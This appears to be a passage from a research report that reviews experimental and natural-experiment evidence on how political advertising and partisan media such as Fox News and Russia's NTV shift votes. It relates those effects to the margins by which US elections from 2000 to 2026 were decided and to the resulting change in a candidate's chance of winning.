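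AI could make ads cheaper to produce, which would let a campaign test more of them, but with diminishing returns. If the true effects of the 2020 presidential ads follow a bell curve, the best of 10 would have an effect of about 1.4 points in a survey and the best of 100 about 1.7. Finding the best ad would also be hard. The presidential tests had about 700 participants per ad, far too few to distinguish ads whose effects differ by a few tenths of a point.

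### Removing political ads from Facebook and Instagram

*The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on ads in the feeds of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. The researchers worked with Meta, which owns both platforms but could not block publication of the results. For a random subset of users, Meta replaced all political ads with other ads during the six weeks before the election. For another random group on Facebook, it removed only ads that advertisers had targeted using their own data, such as lists of particular people. Participants knew that their feeds might change but not that the study concerned ads.

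Facebook users who kept their political ads saw an average of 23 a week, and most of the partisan ones came from the user's own side. Of the ads about the presidential race, 46% asked for donations and only 26% tried to persuade.

Removing the ads had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarization, turnout, opinions of the candidates or belief in the election's legitimacy. The researchers could rule out effects on turnout larger than about 0.7 percentage points. Removing only the targeted ads appeared to increase Donald Trump's vote, but the result is not significant after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. Removing all political ads did not produce the same increase, so the researchers think it was probably chance.

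Ads from two opposing campaigns could both work but cancel out, so that removing all of them would have no net effect. Allcott and colleagues therefore looked at each party's supporters separately. Democrats mostly saw Democratic ads and Republicans mostly saw Republican ones, so removing the ads from either group comes close to removing one side's campaign. The ads increased net votes for the user's own party by an estimated 2 per 100 users (confidence interval −0.2 to 4.2). Each switch counts as two net votes, so if the whole effect came from switching, about one user in 100 switched, with a range of −0.1 to 2.1 points of vote share. The average user saw 55 more presidential ads from their own side than from the other.

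That estimate is not statistically different from zero, but if it is right, the ads were good value. At about $25 per thousand ads shown, it implies 14 net votes for every $1,000 spent, with an interval from −1 to 30. Allcott and colleagues cite a study of television ads that found about 6 votes for the same amount. Their experiment rules out large effects on the average user, but it does not show that the ads were a waste of money.

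Earlier field trials of online ads are mostly less precise. In *Does digital advertising affect vote choice*, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomized Democratic-leaning Facebook and Instagram ads by ZIP code during Florida's 2018 midterm campaign and found very small effects on precinct vote shares. Allcott and colleagues converted that result into net votes per 1,000 ads shown and got −0.4, with a standard error of about 8, compared with 0.35 and a standard error of 0.2 in their own study. The Florida result is therefore compatible with ads that work many times better than theirs, or with ads that lose the candidate many votes.

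The Meta experiment also has limits. Meta invited 14.6 million Facebook users and about 75,000 completed the first survey, so the participants were unusually willing volunteers. The experiment removed ads only in the last six weeks of the campaign, when persuasion is hardest. Much of the advertising was fundraising aimed at supporters, so the result is a poor guide to what a campaign could achieve by using the same ad space only to change minds.

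### Eight months of ads in five battleground states

Another objection to field trials is that they test too little advertising. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout*, quote a pollster who compared such studies to judging whether potato chips affect health by giving each subject one chip. The researchers tested a whole campaign instead. In 2020 Acronym, a left-leaning nonprofit, spent $8.9 million over eight months on social media ads against Trump and for Joe Biden in Arizona, Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. It aimed them at voters who followed politics little or had less education, and whom a statistical model did not place firmly on either side. The treatment group of about 1.7 million saw an average of 754 ads per person, and Acronym withheld the ads from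 a random comparison group of about 290,000.

Based on official records, the campaign's estimated effect on turnout was −0.06 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.17. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people the model scored as leaning toward Biden and fell by 0.3 among those leaning toward Trump. The 0.7-point difference is barely statistically significant. Even if everyone voted the way the model predicted, the difference would amount to roughly 3,000 votes across five states.

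*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* argues that research on average effects neglects the groups that campaigns target. In Acronym's case, there was an effect in those groups, but it was small and expensive to produce.

The experiment measured turnout but not vote choice. Some of the Trump supporters who stayed home may have turned against him, and others may have only lost enthusiasm. Acronym may also have won over people who would have voted anyway, which turnout records cannot show. If it moved even 0.5% of the treatment group from Trump to Biden, that would be about 8,500 switches, far more than it gained through turnout.

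*Null effects of social media ads on voter registration* (Unan et al., 2024) reports three randomized trials in British elections. The ads reached many people and drew fairly high engagement but did not increase registration among under-registered groups.

### Forced exposure and real exposure

The most obvious reason for the gap between survey experiments and field trials is attention. In the 2016 survey experiments, between 91% and 96% of people assigned to watch a campaign ad recalled having seen one, according to the study's *Errata*. In the Florida trial, ads appeared on people's screens more than 1.1 million times but drew only a little over 100,000 full views, roughly one in ten. So most people in the treated areas received much less of the message than a survey participant would. Survey experiments estimate an ad's effect on people who watch it, including many who would have scrolled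 past it at home.

Timing also inflates the survey figure. Participants answer minutes after the ad ends, before they have heard the other side's reply or had time to forget the ad. In the Texas television experiment, an effect of nearly 5 points disappeared within a week. An ad that moves people by 1 point right after they watch it may have almost no effect by election day unless the campaign keeps repeating it, which costs money and shows voters something they have already seen. Some participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly.

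Kalla and Broockman attribute weak persuasion late in a general election to saturation, but saturation affects survey participants too, so it cannot by itself explain why surveys and field trials get different results. It helps explain why survey effects were smaller in the presidential race than in lesser-known contests. It probably also makes the effects fade faster, because participants go straight back to hearing from both sides.

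Part of the gap may be noise. Researchers often report "no effect" from a field study that could not have detected an effect of the size they should expect. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* gives the conversion that Hewitt and colleagues used for 2020 races below the presidency, from 1.51 points in the survey to about 0.015 in the field, or about 100 to 1. The smaller figure appears to be the effect of showing an ad once. At $200 per vote, it implies a price of 3 cents per showing, close to the 2.5 cents that Allcott and colleagues calculated for Facebook.

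The Meta experiment allows a rough check. One user in 100 switching after 55 extra ads is about 0.02 points per ad, which is close to 0.015, given how different the methods are. The interval around the Meta estimate is wide enough that the agreement may be luck. Still, if both figures are roughly right, surveys and field trials are measuring the same weak effect. A single ad that people scroll past has too small an effect for any affordable trial to detect, but dozens of ads together might move one person in 100.

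This also helps interpret the 1% discount that Chen and colleagues applied to their survey results. The discount matches the conversion for one showing of an ad. A campaign that reaches the same voters dozens of times should lose less of the survey effect, provided the later showings still work. Nobody has established whether a similar discount applies to chatbot conversations, which hold attention in a way that ads in a feed do not.

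### An effect size for later comparisons

A reasonable range for the lasting effect of a sustained ad campaign on vote choice in a prominent general election is 0 to 1 percentage point among the people it reaches, with the lower half more likely. The top of that range is about what Allcott and colleagues estimate for six weeks of one side's Facebook ads, and slightly more than the immediate effect of a single presidential ad on people who have to watch it. The lower half fits Kalla and Broockman's average of 0.13 points for late campaign contact, with an upper bound of 0.55. Effects above 1 point are possible, since the interval in the Meta experiment reaches 2.1, but no other evidence on late general-election advertising suggests effects that large.

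A range of 0 to 2 points seems more suitable for contests where voters know little about the choices, such as races for minor offices or referendums on obscure questions. The 2018 ads had an average immediate effect of 2.3 points, and some of that would fade. The range is partly a guess, because none of the large field trials of advertising covered such a contest.

An ad campaign could therefore reverse a one-point result only if it reached almost everyone, its effect fell in the upper half of the general-election range, and the other side's ads stayed the same.

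## Natural experiments on ad spending and partisan media

Randomized trials of advertising usually cover a few weeks of one campaign, and researchers cannot randomly assign a national news channel to half the country for four years. To study whole campaigns and long-term media habits, they look for natural experiments created by accidents of regulation, business or geography. If the accident is unrelated to how people would otherwise have voted, the difference in votes between those who got more of a message and those who got less estimates its effect. Most of these studies use official election results, which already reflect any fading of the effect before election day and do not depend on who answers a survey.

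### Neighboring counties that see different ads

The US Federal Communications Commission uses the ratings company Nielsen's map of media markets to decide which local television stations a cable company must carry in each county. Campaigns buy nearly all their television ads for a whole market at a time. Counties along the boundary between markets hold only about 5% of the markets' population, so they have little influence on how much campaigns spend in each market. Two neighboring counties in the same state can therefore see very different amounts of advertising just because a boundary runs between them.

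*Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018) uses two rural Illinois counties to illustrate how much ad exposure can differ between similar neighbors. Fayette County had about 22,100 residents and a median household income of $41,300, and neighboring Shelby County had about 22,400 residents and a median of $44,600. Fayette belongs to the St. Louis market, which also serves Missouri, where the 2008 presidential race was close. In the last 60 days of that race, stations in the St. Louis market aired thousands of presidential ads, while stations in Shelby's market aired fewer than 20.

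Spenkuch and Toniatti compared such neighbors in the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012. When the average adult saw about 22 more ads for one candidate than for the other, that candidate's margin improved by about half a percentage point, or a quarter of a point of vote share. That is about 0.01 points of vote share per ad seen, close to the 0.015 that Hewitt and colleagues assumed for one showing of an ad and the 0.02 implied by the Meta experiment. Because the methods are so different, the agreement makes all three figures more believable.

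Comparing neighbors across the boundary matters because campaigns choose where to advertise. In a simple comparison of counties, turnout was 0.21 percentage points higher for every ten additional ads per adult. Between neighboring counties, the difference almost disappeared, apparently because campaigns advertise most where people are likely to vote anyway. Spenkuch and Toniatti found that income, demographics and other measurable traits explained less than 1% of the variation in which neighbor saw more ads. They acknowledge that nobody can rule out differences in unmeasured traits.

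### Larger effects in lower-profile races

Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022), in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, applied the same comparison to more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018. They counted how many more times stations aired ads for one party's candidate than for the other's in the last two months of the campaign, and estimated how much a lead of 100 airings added to a candidate's vote share. The last column of the table, calculated from their estimates, shows the lead a candidate would need in every media market to gain half a point of vote share, enough to reverse a one-point loss.

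| Office | Vote share gained from a 100-airing lead (points) | Lead needed to gain half a point |
|---|---|---|
| President | 0.018 | about 2,800 airings |
| Senate | 0.038 | about 1,300 |
| Governor | 0.055 | about 900 |
| House | 0.084 | about 600 |
| State attorney general | 0.192 | about 260 |
| State treasurer | 0.352 | about 140 |

In presidential races, a candidate's lead in ads aired varies across counties with a standard deviation of about 1,200, so a lead of 2,800 in every county would be exceptional. In races for treasurer, each party's candidate airs fewer than 100 ads in the average county, so a single wealthy donor could probably pay for a lead of 140.

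Sides and colleagues attribute the pattern to how little voters know about candidates for lower offices. In surveys from 2006 to 2018, 15% of respondents could not place the presidential candidates on a scale from liberal to conservative, compared with 37% for Senate candidates and 47% for House candidates. Advertising also reduced these "don't know" answers more in congressional races than in presidential ones. Broockman and Kalla tested the same explanation with Trump and Biden, and it fits the large effects of campaign contact in ballot measures.

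The two research teams disagree about whether ads change minds or change who votes. Spenkuch and Toniatti used the voting records of registered voters living near a market boundary. On the side with fewer Democratic ads, registered Democrats were 5 to 6 points less likely to vote than registered Republicans, and the gap was almost 2 points smaller on the other side. They calculate that these turnout shifts could account for most of the ads' effect on presidential results. Sides and colleagues found no link between ad leads and party turnout in neighboring counties. They also found that ads for one candidate did not help others of the same party on the ballot, as would be expected if the ads worked by bringing supporters to the polls.

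For lower offices, Sides and colleagues have the better argument, because turnout cannot explain why an ad has 10 to 20 times as much effect in a race for attorney general or treasurer as in the presidential race on the same ballot. For president, where the total effect is a fraction of a point, either explanation could be right.

Neither study provides much evidence about today's online campaigns, because the data cover broadcast television and end in 2018. The counties along market boundaries are also less populous and poorer than average, but Sides and colleagues got similar or slightly larger estimates for most offices when they included all counties. They found no sign that television ads became less effective over the period.

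### How opposing campaigns cancel out

In the last 60 days of the 2008 presidential race, the average adult saw about 45 ads for Barack Obama and almost 30 for John McCain. Spenkuch and Toniatti estimate that this advertising affected about 2.2 million voting decisions, most of which offset each other. If Obama had advertised only as much as McCain, his lead would have shrunk by just over half a million votes.

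When both sides advertise, only the difference in the number of ads changes the result. In a governor's race where one side airs 1,500 ads and the other 1,000, the first side's 500-ad lead gains it about 0.28 points by the estimate above. This holds if both sides' ads are equally persuasive and the thousandth ad works about as well as the first. Both studies found roughly constant returns, and Sides and colleagues saw signs of diminishing returns only at very high volumes.

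An effective tactic can fail to change the result when both sides use it, so a new tactic is most valuable while only one side has it. Sides and colleagues estimate that a vote costs about $365 in television ads for president, $200 for Senate and $125 for governor. At the presidential price, a $10 million advantage in one state would win about 27,000 votes, enough to have changed the 2016 result in Michigan or Wisconsin, but an opponent could cancel it by spending another $10 million.

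### The arrival of Fox News

A campaign can match its opponent's ads within days, but a party that faces a hostile news channel cannot quickly start a friendly one. Fox News, which is more conservative than the other main television news sources, started in October 1996. Cable companies added it at different times, partly because some signed agreements with it earlier than others. By November 2000, AT&T Broadband offered the channel in 32.5% of the towns it served, while Adelphia, which had signed late, offered it in only 7.5%.

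DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, compared 9,256 towns with and without Fox News. Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, the Republican vote share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had the channel. Since about 35% of households could get it, DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate the national effect at roughly 200,000 votes, which they think was probably decisive in so close an election.

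DellaVigna and Kaplan checked whether Fox News had reached towns that were already becoming more conservative. They found that towns that would later get the channel had not shifted toward the Republicans between 1988 and 1996. However, they also mention an earlier draft of the paper that found no effect, so the result depends somewhat on data and method.

Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, later found that nearly 40% of the places DellaVigna and Kaplan had classified as lacking Fox News on cable in 2000 actually had it. Random mistakes would normally make an effect look too small, but with better data the estimate fell to between 0.26 and 0.36 points. The mistakes were therefore probably not random, and the smaller figure seems safer.

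Fox News also affected elections that it barely covered. DellaVigna and Kaplan found a Republican gain of about 0.7 points in Senate races, which was not significantly larger in New York, where Fox News paid close attention to Hillary Clinton's campaign. Television ads for one office do not help the party's other candidates, so Fox News seems to have changed people's general political outlook in a way that ads do not.

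### Channel numbers

By the mid-2000s nearly every cable system carried Fox News, so researchers could no longer compare towns with and without it. Martin and Yurukoglu used its channel number instead. People watch a channel more when it has a low number, and cable companies often numbered new channels in the order they added them. Lowering Fox News's channel number by one standard deviation led people to watch it for about 2.5 more minutes a week. They estimate that this extra viewing raised the Republican presidential vote by 0.3 points among the people who watched more because of the number.

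Fox News's channel position did not predict how an area had voted in 1996. *Bias in cable news*, a summary of the research from Microeconomic Insights, describes a further check using satellite subscribers, who all see one national lineup. The local cable number should be related to how much Fox News they watch only if it also reflects local tastes, and it was not related. The same method put MSNBC's influence at about zero, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out an influence.

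Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model in which people choose how much news to watch, the news gradually changes their ideology, and their ideology affects what they watch next. Using it, they estimated that removing Fox News would have lowered the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.46 points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Yurukoglu said the effect was larger than he and Martin had expected.

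The figure for 2000 is close to the direct estimates from comparing towns with and without the channel. The later figures can't be checked this way, because by then almost everywhere had it. They extrapolate from the measured effect of watching a few extra minutes a week to the effect of removing the whole channel, and they depend on the model's assumptions about how viewing and ideology reinforce each other. It is reasonable to think the effect grew, since the audience grew and the coverage moved further to the right, but the 6-point figure is an extrapolation, not a measurement.

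### Independent television in Russia

The largest measured effect comes from Russia's 1999 parliamentary election. NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and about three-quarters of the population could receive it. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011), in *Media and Political Persuasion*, argue that once they account for an area's measurable characteristics, whether it got the signal was largely a matter of chance. Access to NTV cut the vote for the government's party by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points and reduced turnout by 3.8 points.

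Voters there were unusually unsettled. In the survey that Enikolopov and colleagues used, 11% intended to vote for the pro-government party, Unity, and 28% later reported doing so. American voters rarely shift that much in a month, so the 8.9-point effect would probably not carry over to a country with established parties.

NTV also had a far larger audience. In the survey, 61% of respondents watched it, while 17% of Americans in a 2000 survey recalled watching Fox News in the past week. Researchers compare such cases using the *persuasion rate*, which is the percentage of people who change their behavior because of a message, counting only those it could still win over. Spenkuch and Toniatti cite rates of 7.7% for NTV and 11.6% for Fox News. NTV seems to have moved many more votes mainly because so many people watched it.

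Persuasion rates are uncertain and depend on who counts as a viewer. DellaVigna and Kaplan calculate that Fox News persuaded 3% to 8% of its non-Republican viewers if a viewer is anyone who recalled watching in the past week, but 11% to 28% if a viewer is someone whose diary recorded at least a full half hour. Both calculations use the same number of votes, so the definition that counts fewer viewers gives a higher rate.

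### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

Because people choose which news channel to watch, Broockman and Kalla ran an experiment, described in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025). According to CJR (2022), a magazine about journalism, they recruited roughly 800 registered voters, about 92% of them Republicans, who reported watching about 14 hours of Fox News a week. In September 2020, the researchers paid a random group of more than 300 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead and quizzed them on what they had seen. The group watched nearly six hours of CNN a week.

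Fox News viewers who were paid to watch CNN learned new information, and some of their attitudes became more moderate. TheWrap's *Researchers Paid Fox News Viewers to Watch CNN* mentions changes in their views on COVID-19 and voting by mail. Broockman and Kalla attribute much of this to partisan coverage filtering, their term for a channel reporting the stories that help its side and leaving out those that don't. A viewer who trusts every report on such a channel can end up with a distorted picture.

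The experiment shows that even committed partisans can change some of their views in the weeks before a presidential election, when campaign contact has almost no average effect. But participants watched more CNN and less Fox News at the same time, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Changing one's view on mail-in ballots is also a much smaller shift than voting for the other party. Paying people to watch for a month cost roughly $380 per person, about what Sides and colleagues estimate it costs to gain one presidential vote through advertising, and few of these people would have watched without the payment.

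### Why months of exposure can move more votes

The table puts the estimates on the same scale, using the hypothetical electorate of 5 million in which 25,000 switched votes reverse a one-point result. It compares exposing the whole electorate with exposing nobody.

| Exposure | Change in vote share (points) | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of 22 presidential ads per adult | 0.25 | 12,500 |
| Fox News on local cable, 2000, original data | 0.4 to 0.7 | 20,000 to 35,000 |
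| Fox News on local cable, 2000, corrected data | 0.26 to 0.36 | 13,000 to 18,000 |
| Removal of Fox News, 2008, modeled | 6.34 | 317,000 |
| NTV in Russia, 1999 | 8.9 | 445,000 |

The corrected estimate of Fox News's effect in 2000 is barely larger than the effect of an ordinary advertising lead. But Fox News was only four years old then, and the estimate is an average over everyone in a town, most of whom did not watch the channel. The effect on those who did watch was probably much larger than that of any ad campaign.

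Viewing time probably accounts for most of that difference. Spenkuch and Toniatti calculate that a viewer would have to see about 500 ads for advertising to be as persuasive as exposure to Fox News. Those ads would take a little over four hours to watch, about as much television as the Fox viewers in Broockman and Kalla's experiment watched in two days. An ad may well be more persuasive per minute than the news, but no campaign gets hours of a voter's attention every week.

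Regular exposure also makes up for decay, because someone who watches the same channel every evening hears its view again before the effect of the last broadcast has worn off. DellaVigna and Kaplan considered whether the effect would fade over the years as viewers learned to discount a slanted source, but they found no decline between 2000 and 2004. Any daily source could have the same advantage, including a chatbot that people regularly ask about politics.

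Other sources of information seem to offer some protection. The Fox News effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels, and Enikolopov and colleagues found that NTV had less effect on Russians who knew more about politics or used other sources of political news. NTV had more effect on retired people, who watched more television. According to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Broockman told an audience that partisan media are powerful partly because their viewers do not want to watch anything else.

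## How few votes decide an election

A campaign's lasting effect on the vote in a prominent general election is probably between zero and one percentage point. Some elections have been decided by much less than one point, and others by margins so large that no plausible campaign could have changed the winner.

### Close results since 2000

Each American state has a number of electoral votes, and nearly every state gives all of them to the candidate who wins there. A candidate needs 270 of the 538 to become president, so a few voters in a closely contested state can matter more than millions elsewhere.

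Florida decided the 2000 presidential election. According to the official returns in the Federal Election Commission's *Federal Elections 2000*, George W. Bush received 2,912,790 votes there and Al Gore 2,912,253. If 269 Bush voters, about one in 22,000 of the people who voted in Florida, had switched to Gore, Gore would have become president.

The FEC's *Official 2016 Presidential General Election Results* (2017) gives the votes in Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, the states that decided the 2016 election. For 2020, the Arizona figure comes from the U.S. House Clerk's *Statistics of the Presidential and Congressional Election of November 3, 2020* (2021), and the Wisconsin figure comes from MIT data on the website Akashic. The 2024 state margins come from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank. The number of voters who would have had to switch candidates to change a state's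 result is half the margin, plus enough to break a tie.

| Contest | Winner's margin (votes) | Switches to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, president, 2000 | 537 | 269 |
| Michigan, president, 2016 | 10,704 | 5,353 |
| Wisconsin, president, 2016 | 22,748 | 11,375 |
| Pennsylvania, president, 2016 | 44,292 | 22,147 |
| Arizona, president, 2020 | 10,457 | 5,229 |
| Georgia, president, 2020 | 11,779 | 5,890 |
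| Wisconsin, president, 2020 | 20,682 | 10,342 |
| Wisconsin, president, 2024 | 29,397 | 14,699 |
| Michigan, president, 2024 | 80,103 | 40,052 |
| Pennsylvania, president, 2024 | about 120,000 | about 60,000 |
| Iowa 1st district, House, 2024 | about 800 | about 400 |
| Colorado 8th district, House, 2024 | about 2,450 | about 1,225 |
| Pennsylvania 7th district, House, 2024 | about 4,060 | about 2,030 |

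To win in 2016, Hillary Clinton also needed Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, which would have taken 38,875 voters switching to her from Donald Trump, or about one for every 3,500 votes cast nationwide. In 2020, if 21,461 Joe Biden voters in Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin had switched to Trump, each candidate would have had 269 electoral votes. The House of Representatives would then have chosen the president, with one vote for each state's delegation, and Republicans controlled most delegations. To win outright, Trump would also have needed a congressional district in Nebraska that awards its own electoral vote, which brings the total to about 32,500 switched votes.

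To win in 2024, Kamala Harris needed about 115,000 Trump voters to switch to her. CFR's figure of 229,726 is the number of votes she would have had to add if Trump had kept all of his. Its figures of 78,000 for 2016 and 65,000 for 2020 are also about twice the number of switches needed.

The House was closer. Republicans won 220 seats and Democrats 215, according to the Office of the Clerk, U.S. House of Representatives' *Statistics of the Presidential and Congressional Election of November 5, 2024* (2025), so three more wins would have given Democrats control. In the three closest seats that Republicans won, fewer than 3,700 voters switching from Republican to Democrat would have been enough.

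### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won the national House vote in November 2026 by 56% to 42%. NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026) calls the 14-point margin the biggest since the elections after Watergate. By early December they had 260 seats and Republicans 173, with two Louisiana runoffs due on December 12, according to The Rio Times' *Minnesota Recount Flips a US House Seat* (2026). Democrats would have had to lose 43 of those seats to fall short of a majority. They also won 56 of the 100 Senate seats.

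More than 7% of voters would have to switch sides to reverse a 14-point margin. That share is several times the effect of any campaign contact or advertising that researchers have measured late in a general election. In the hypothetical electorate of 5 million, it is more than 350,000 people. Even a campaign that reached every voter and had a lasting effect of one point would win over only 50,000.

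Several individual races in the same election were very close:

- In Minnesota's 1st district, Democrat Jake Johnson beat the Republican incumbent, Brad Finstad, by 163,154 votes to 162,837 in a hand recount. The count was unofficial until the state's canvassing board met on December 8. The margin was 317 votes, so 159 switches would have reversed it.
- In North Carolina's 5th district, Democrat Chuck Hubbard led by about 330 votes out of more than 286,000 before a recount, according to The Rio Times' *Recounts Loom in Three Tight US House Races* (2026). PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026) reports that he won.
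- In Florida's 27th district, Republican María Elvira Salazar kept her seat by 1,086 votes after a recount, as The Miami Hurricane's *Maria Elvira Salazar wins Florida's 27th Congressional District following recount* (2026) reports. Reversing that would have taken 544 switches.
- Four members of New Hampshire's state House won by a single vote, according to a Boston Globe report quoted in Political Wire's *Recounts Find Four Who Won by a Single Vote* (2026).

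A very small persuasive effect could have changed who won one of these seats, but none of the congressional races would have changed control of the House. The recounts hardly changed the margins. Johnson's lead fell by seven votes and Salazar's by four. The largest change in House recounts back to 1986 was 121 votes, according to a check by the Minnesota television station KTTC, cited in The Rio Times.

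### The chance that one vote decides

A *pivotal voter* is one whose choice decides the outcome. *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote* (Mulligan and Hunter, 2003) estimates how often that happens, using more than 16,000 elections to Congress since 1898 and about 40,000 state legislative elections. It counts the votes for candidates who tied or won by one vote. These were about one in 100,000 votes in congressional elections and one in 15,000 in state legislative elections, where fewer people vote. Only one of the congressional races, in Buffalo in 1910, was decided by a single vote.

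Their method does not work for presidential elections, because there have been too few of them. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2012), in *What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?*, instead used forecasts based on polls from a week before the 2008 election. A vote decides the presidency only if the voter's state is tied and its electoral votes are needed to win nationally, so they multiplied the chance that a state's electoral votes would be needed by the chance that the state would be tied if they were. A voter in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire or Colorado had about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the presidency. The national average was 1 in 60 million.

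These chances are tiny for one person, but they add up for a campaign. If one added vote in Virginia raised a candidate's chance of becoming president by 1 in 10 million, switching 25,000 votes would have raised it by about 0.5 percentage points, because each switch changes the margin by two. This estimate is rough because the chance per vote changes as the expected margin moves. The effect is also much smaller than one might expect from the fact that 269 people could have changed the result in 2000, because nobody knew in advance who those people were.

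### Why hindsight misleads

The numbers in the table are minimums, which assume that every switch happens exactly where it is needed. In 2016 a persuader could have known that Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania might be close, but not that they would decide the election while Florida and North Carolina would not. If the persuader had instead won over the same share of voters everywhere, about 0.38% would have had to switch to reverse all three states, because Wisconsin had the largest percentage margin of the three. That is roughly 520,000 people nationwide, 13 times the 38,875 in the table.

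A close result in a state also does not mean that the state could have changed who won the election. Gore won New Mexico in 2000 by 366 votes, a smaller lead than Bush's in Florida, but reversing it would only have given Bush a bigger victory. New Hampshire, which Bush won by 7,211 votes, got far less attention than Florida. Yet if 3,606 Bush voters there had switched to Gore, Gore would have become president, because Bush finished with 271 electoral votes, one more than he needed.

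Minnesota's 1st district is a more extreme case. Finstad had won it by 17 points in 2024, according to FOX 9's *Jake Johnson continues to lead in Minnesota's 1st Congressional District after recount* (2026), and Trump had won it by 12. A persuader choosing targets from those results would probably have ignored the district. Republicans won the national House vote by about 2.6 points in 2024, according to the Clerk's totals, so the country moved almost 17 points toward the Democrats in two years. Local factors may have helped or hurt Finstad, but a national swing of that size was enough to erase nearly all of his lead.

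Voters are easier to persuade long before an election, but that is also when campaigns know least about which races will be close.

### The gain in an uncertain race

Three quantities determine how much a campaign raises its chance of winning. The expected margin, m, is the candidate's forecast lead in percentage points, which is negative if the candidate is behind. The forecast error, σ, is the standard deviation of the difference between the forecast and the result. The shift, Δ, is how much the campaign changes the margin.

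If forecast errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, the chance of winning is Φ(m/σ), where Φ is the share of the curve below a given point. Adding a small Δ to the margin raises that chance by approximately:

**gain in the chance of winning ≈ φ(m/σ) × Δ/σ**

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve. It is about 0.4 in the middle and falls quickly on either side, so the same shift changes the chance of winning much more in a close race than in a lopsided one.

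In a toss-up, where m is 0, and with σ at 3 points, a 1-point shift adds 0.4 × 1/3, or about 13 percentage points, to the candidate's chance of winning, raising it from 50% to about 63%. If the candidate is expected to win or lose by 14 points, the height of the curve at 14/3 is less than 0.00001, so the same shift adds practically nothing. The table gives the gain in percentage points from a 1-point shift in the margin.

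| Expected margin | Gain if σ is 3 points | Gain if σ is 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 13.3 | 8.0 |
| 3 points | 8.1 | 6.7 |
| 6 points | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| 14 points | less than 0.001 | 0.2 |

More uncertainty makes persuasion less valuable in a toss-up, because a large surprise is more likely to outweigh the votes it shifts, but more valuable in a race that looks safe, because the forecast is more likely to be badly wrong. The figures for a 14-point margin are the least reliable, since very large forecast errors happen more often than a normal curve predicts, but the gain from persuasion would still be small.

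A 1-point shift in the margin requires only a half-point change in vote share. The shift is net, so it is zero if the other side responds with an equally effective campaign.

The formula also gives the chance that one vote decides the election. In a toss-up among 5 million voters with σ at 3 points, one added vote raises a candidate's chance of winning by about 1 in 380,000. If the expected margin is 14 points instead, the increase is about 1 in 20 billion.

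### Polling errors and common shocks

σ should reflect how wrong forecasts usually are. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, reviewed polls from the final two weeks of the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. National polls missed the presidential margin by an average of 2.2 points in 2016 and 4.5 in 2020, and state polls in 2020 missed it by 5.1. A σ of 3 points is therefore reasonable for a national vote, but perhaps too small for one state.

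These are errors in individual polls. Averaging many polls reduces the error that comes from who happened to answer, but most of the error in 2020 had other causes. The national polls were too favorable to Democrats by 3.9 points on average, so averaging more of them would not have helped much.

*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) found the same problem in 4,221 polls of 608 state races between 1998 and 2014. The typical error in a candidate's share of the vote was about 3.5 points, twice what the pollsters' stated margins of error implied. Polls of the same race shared an error of about 2 points on average. An error in one candidate's share counts twice in the margin, so the shared error in the margin was about 4 points, which corresponds to a σ of about 5 if such errors follow a bell curve. The last column of the table is therefore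 the better guide to a single state.

A *common shock* is an event or error that moves many voters in the same direction at once, such as a recession, a scandal or a mistake that many polling companies share. Without common shocks, large elections would be far more predictable. If 5 million people each voted by tossing a coin, their choices would nearly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the margin would be about 0.045 points, or about 2,200 votes. A campaign that shifted the margin by 0.1 points would then raise its chance of winning from 50% to almost 99%. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the same shift raises it to only about 51.3%.

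A model of independent voters therefore makes a tiny effect look far more powerful in a toss-up than it is. The model also describes real elections poorly. Mulligan and Hunter found that very close results were rarer than the coin-toss model predicts, as one would expect if large groups of voters move together.

The same shock can also move several states at once. Trump won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania in 2016 by less than 0.8 points each, and a national shift of that size toward Clinton would have reversed all three. Forecasters who treat state errors as independent will greatly underestimate the chance of close states all going the same way. Persuading voters in one state is worth more if the others are also close, since winning Michigan alone would not have made Clinton president.

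### What a small effect is worth

The formula puts the earlier estimates on a common scale. Kalla and Broockman's best estimate for the effect of late campaign contact is 0.13 points of vote share, or 0.26 points of margin. If a campaign could reach every voter, this contact would raise its chance of winning a toss-up by about 3.5 percentage points if σ is 3 points and about 2 if σ is 5. Reaching a quarter of voters would raise it by less than one percentage point.

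Television advertising does somewhat better because it reaches more people. In Spenkuch and Toniatti's study, a lead of 22 presidential ads per adult moved the margin by about half a point, which would raise the chance of winning a toss-up election by 4 to 7 percentage points. That is worth a lot of money to a presidential campaign, even though the ads persuade only about one voter in 400.

Small gains also add up across many elections. Suppose a party can shift the margin by one point in 40 toss-up House districts, and σ is 6 points because pollsters rarely survey single districts. The party's chance of winning each district rises by about 6.6 percentage points, which adds between two and three seats on average. In most years that would not change who controls the House, but in 2024 three seats would have been enough.

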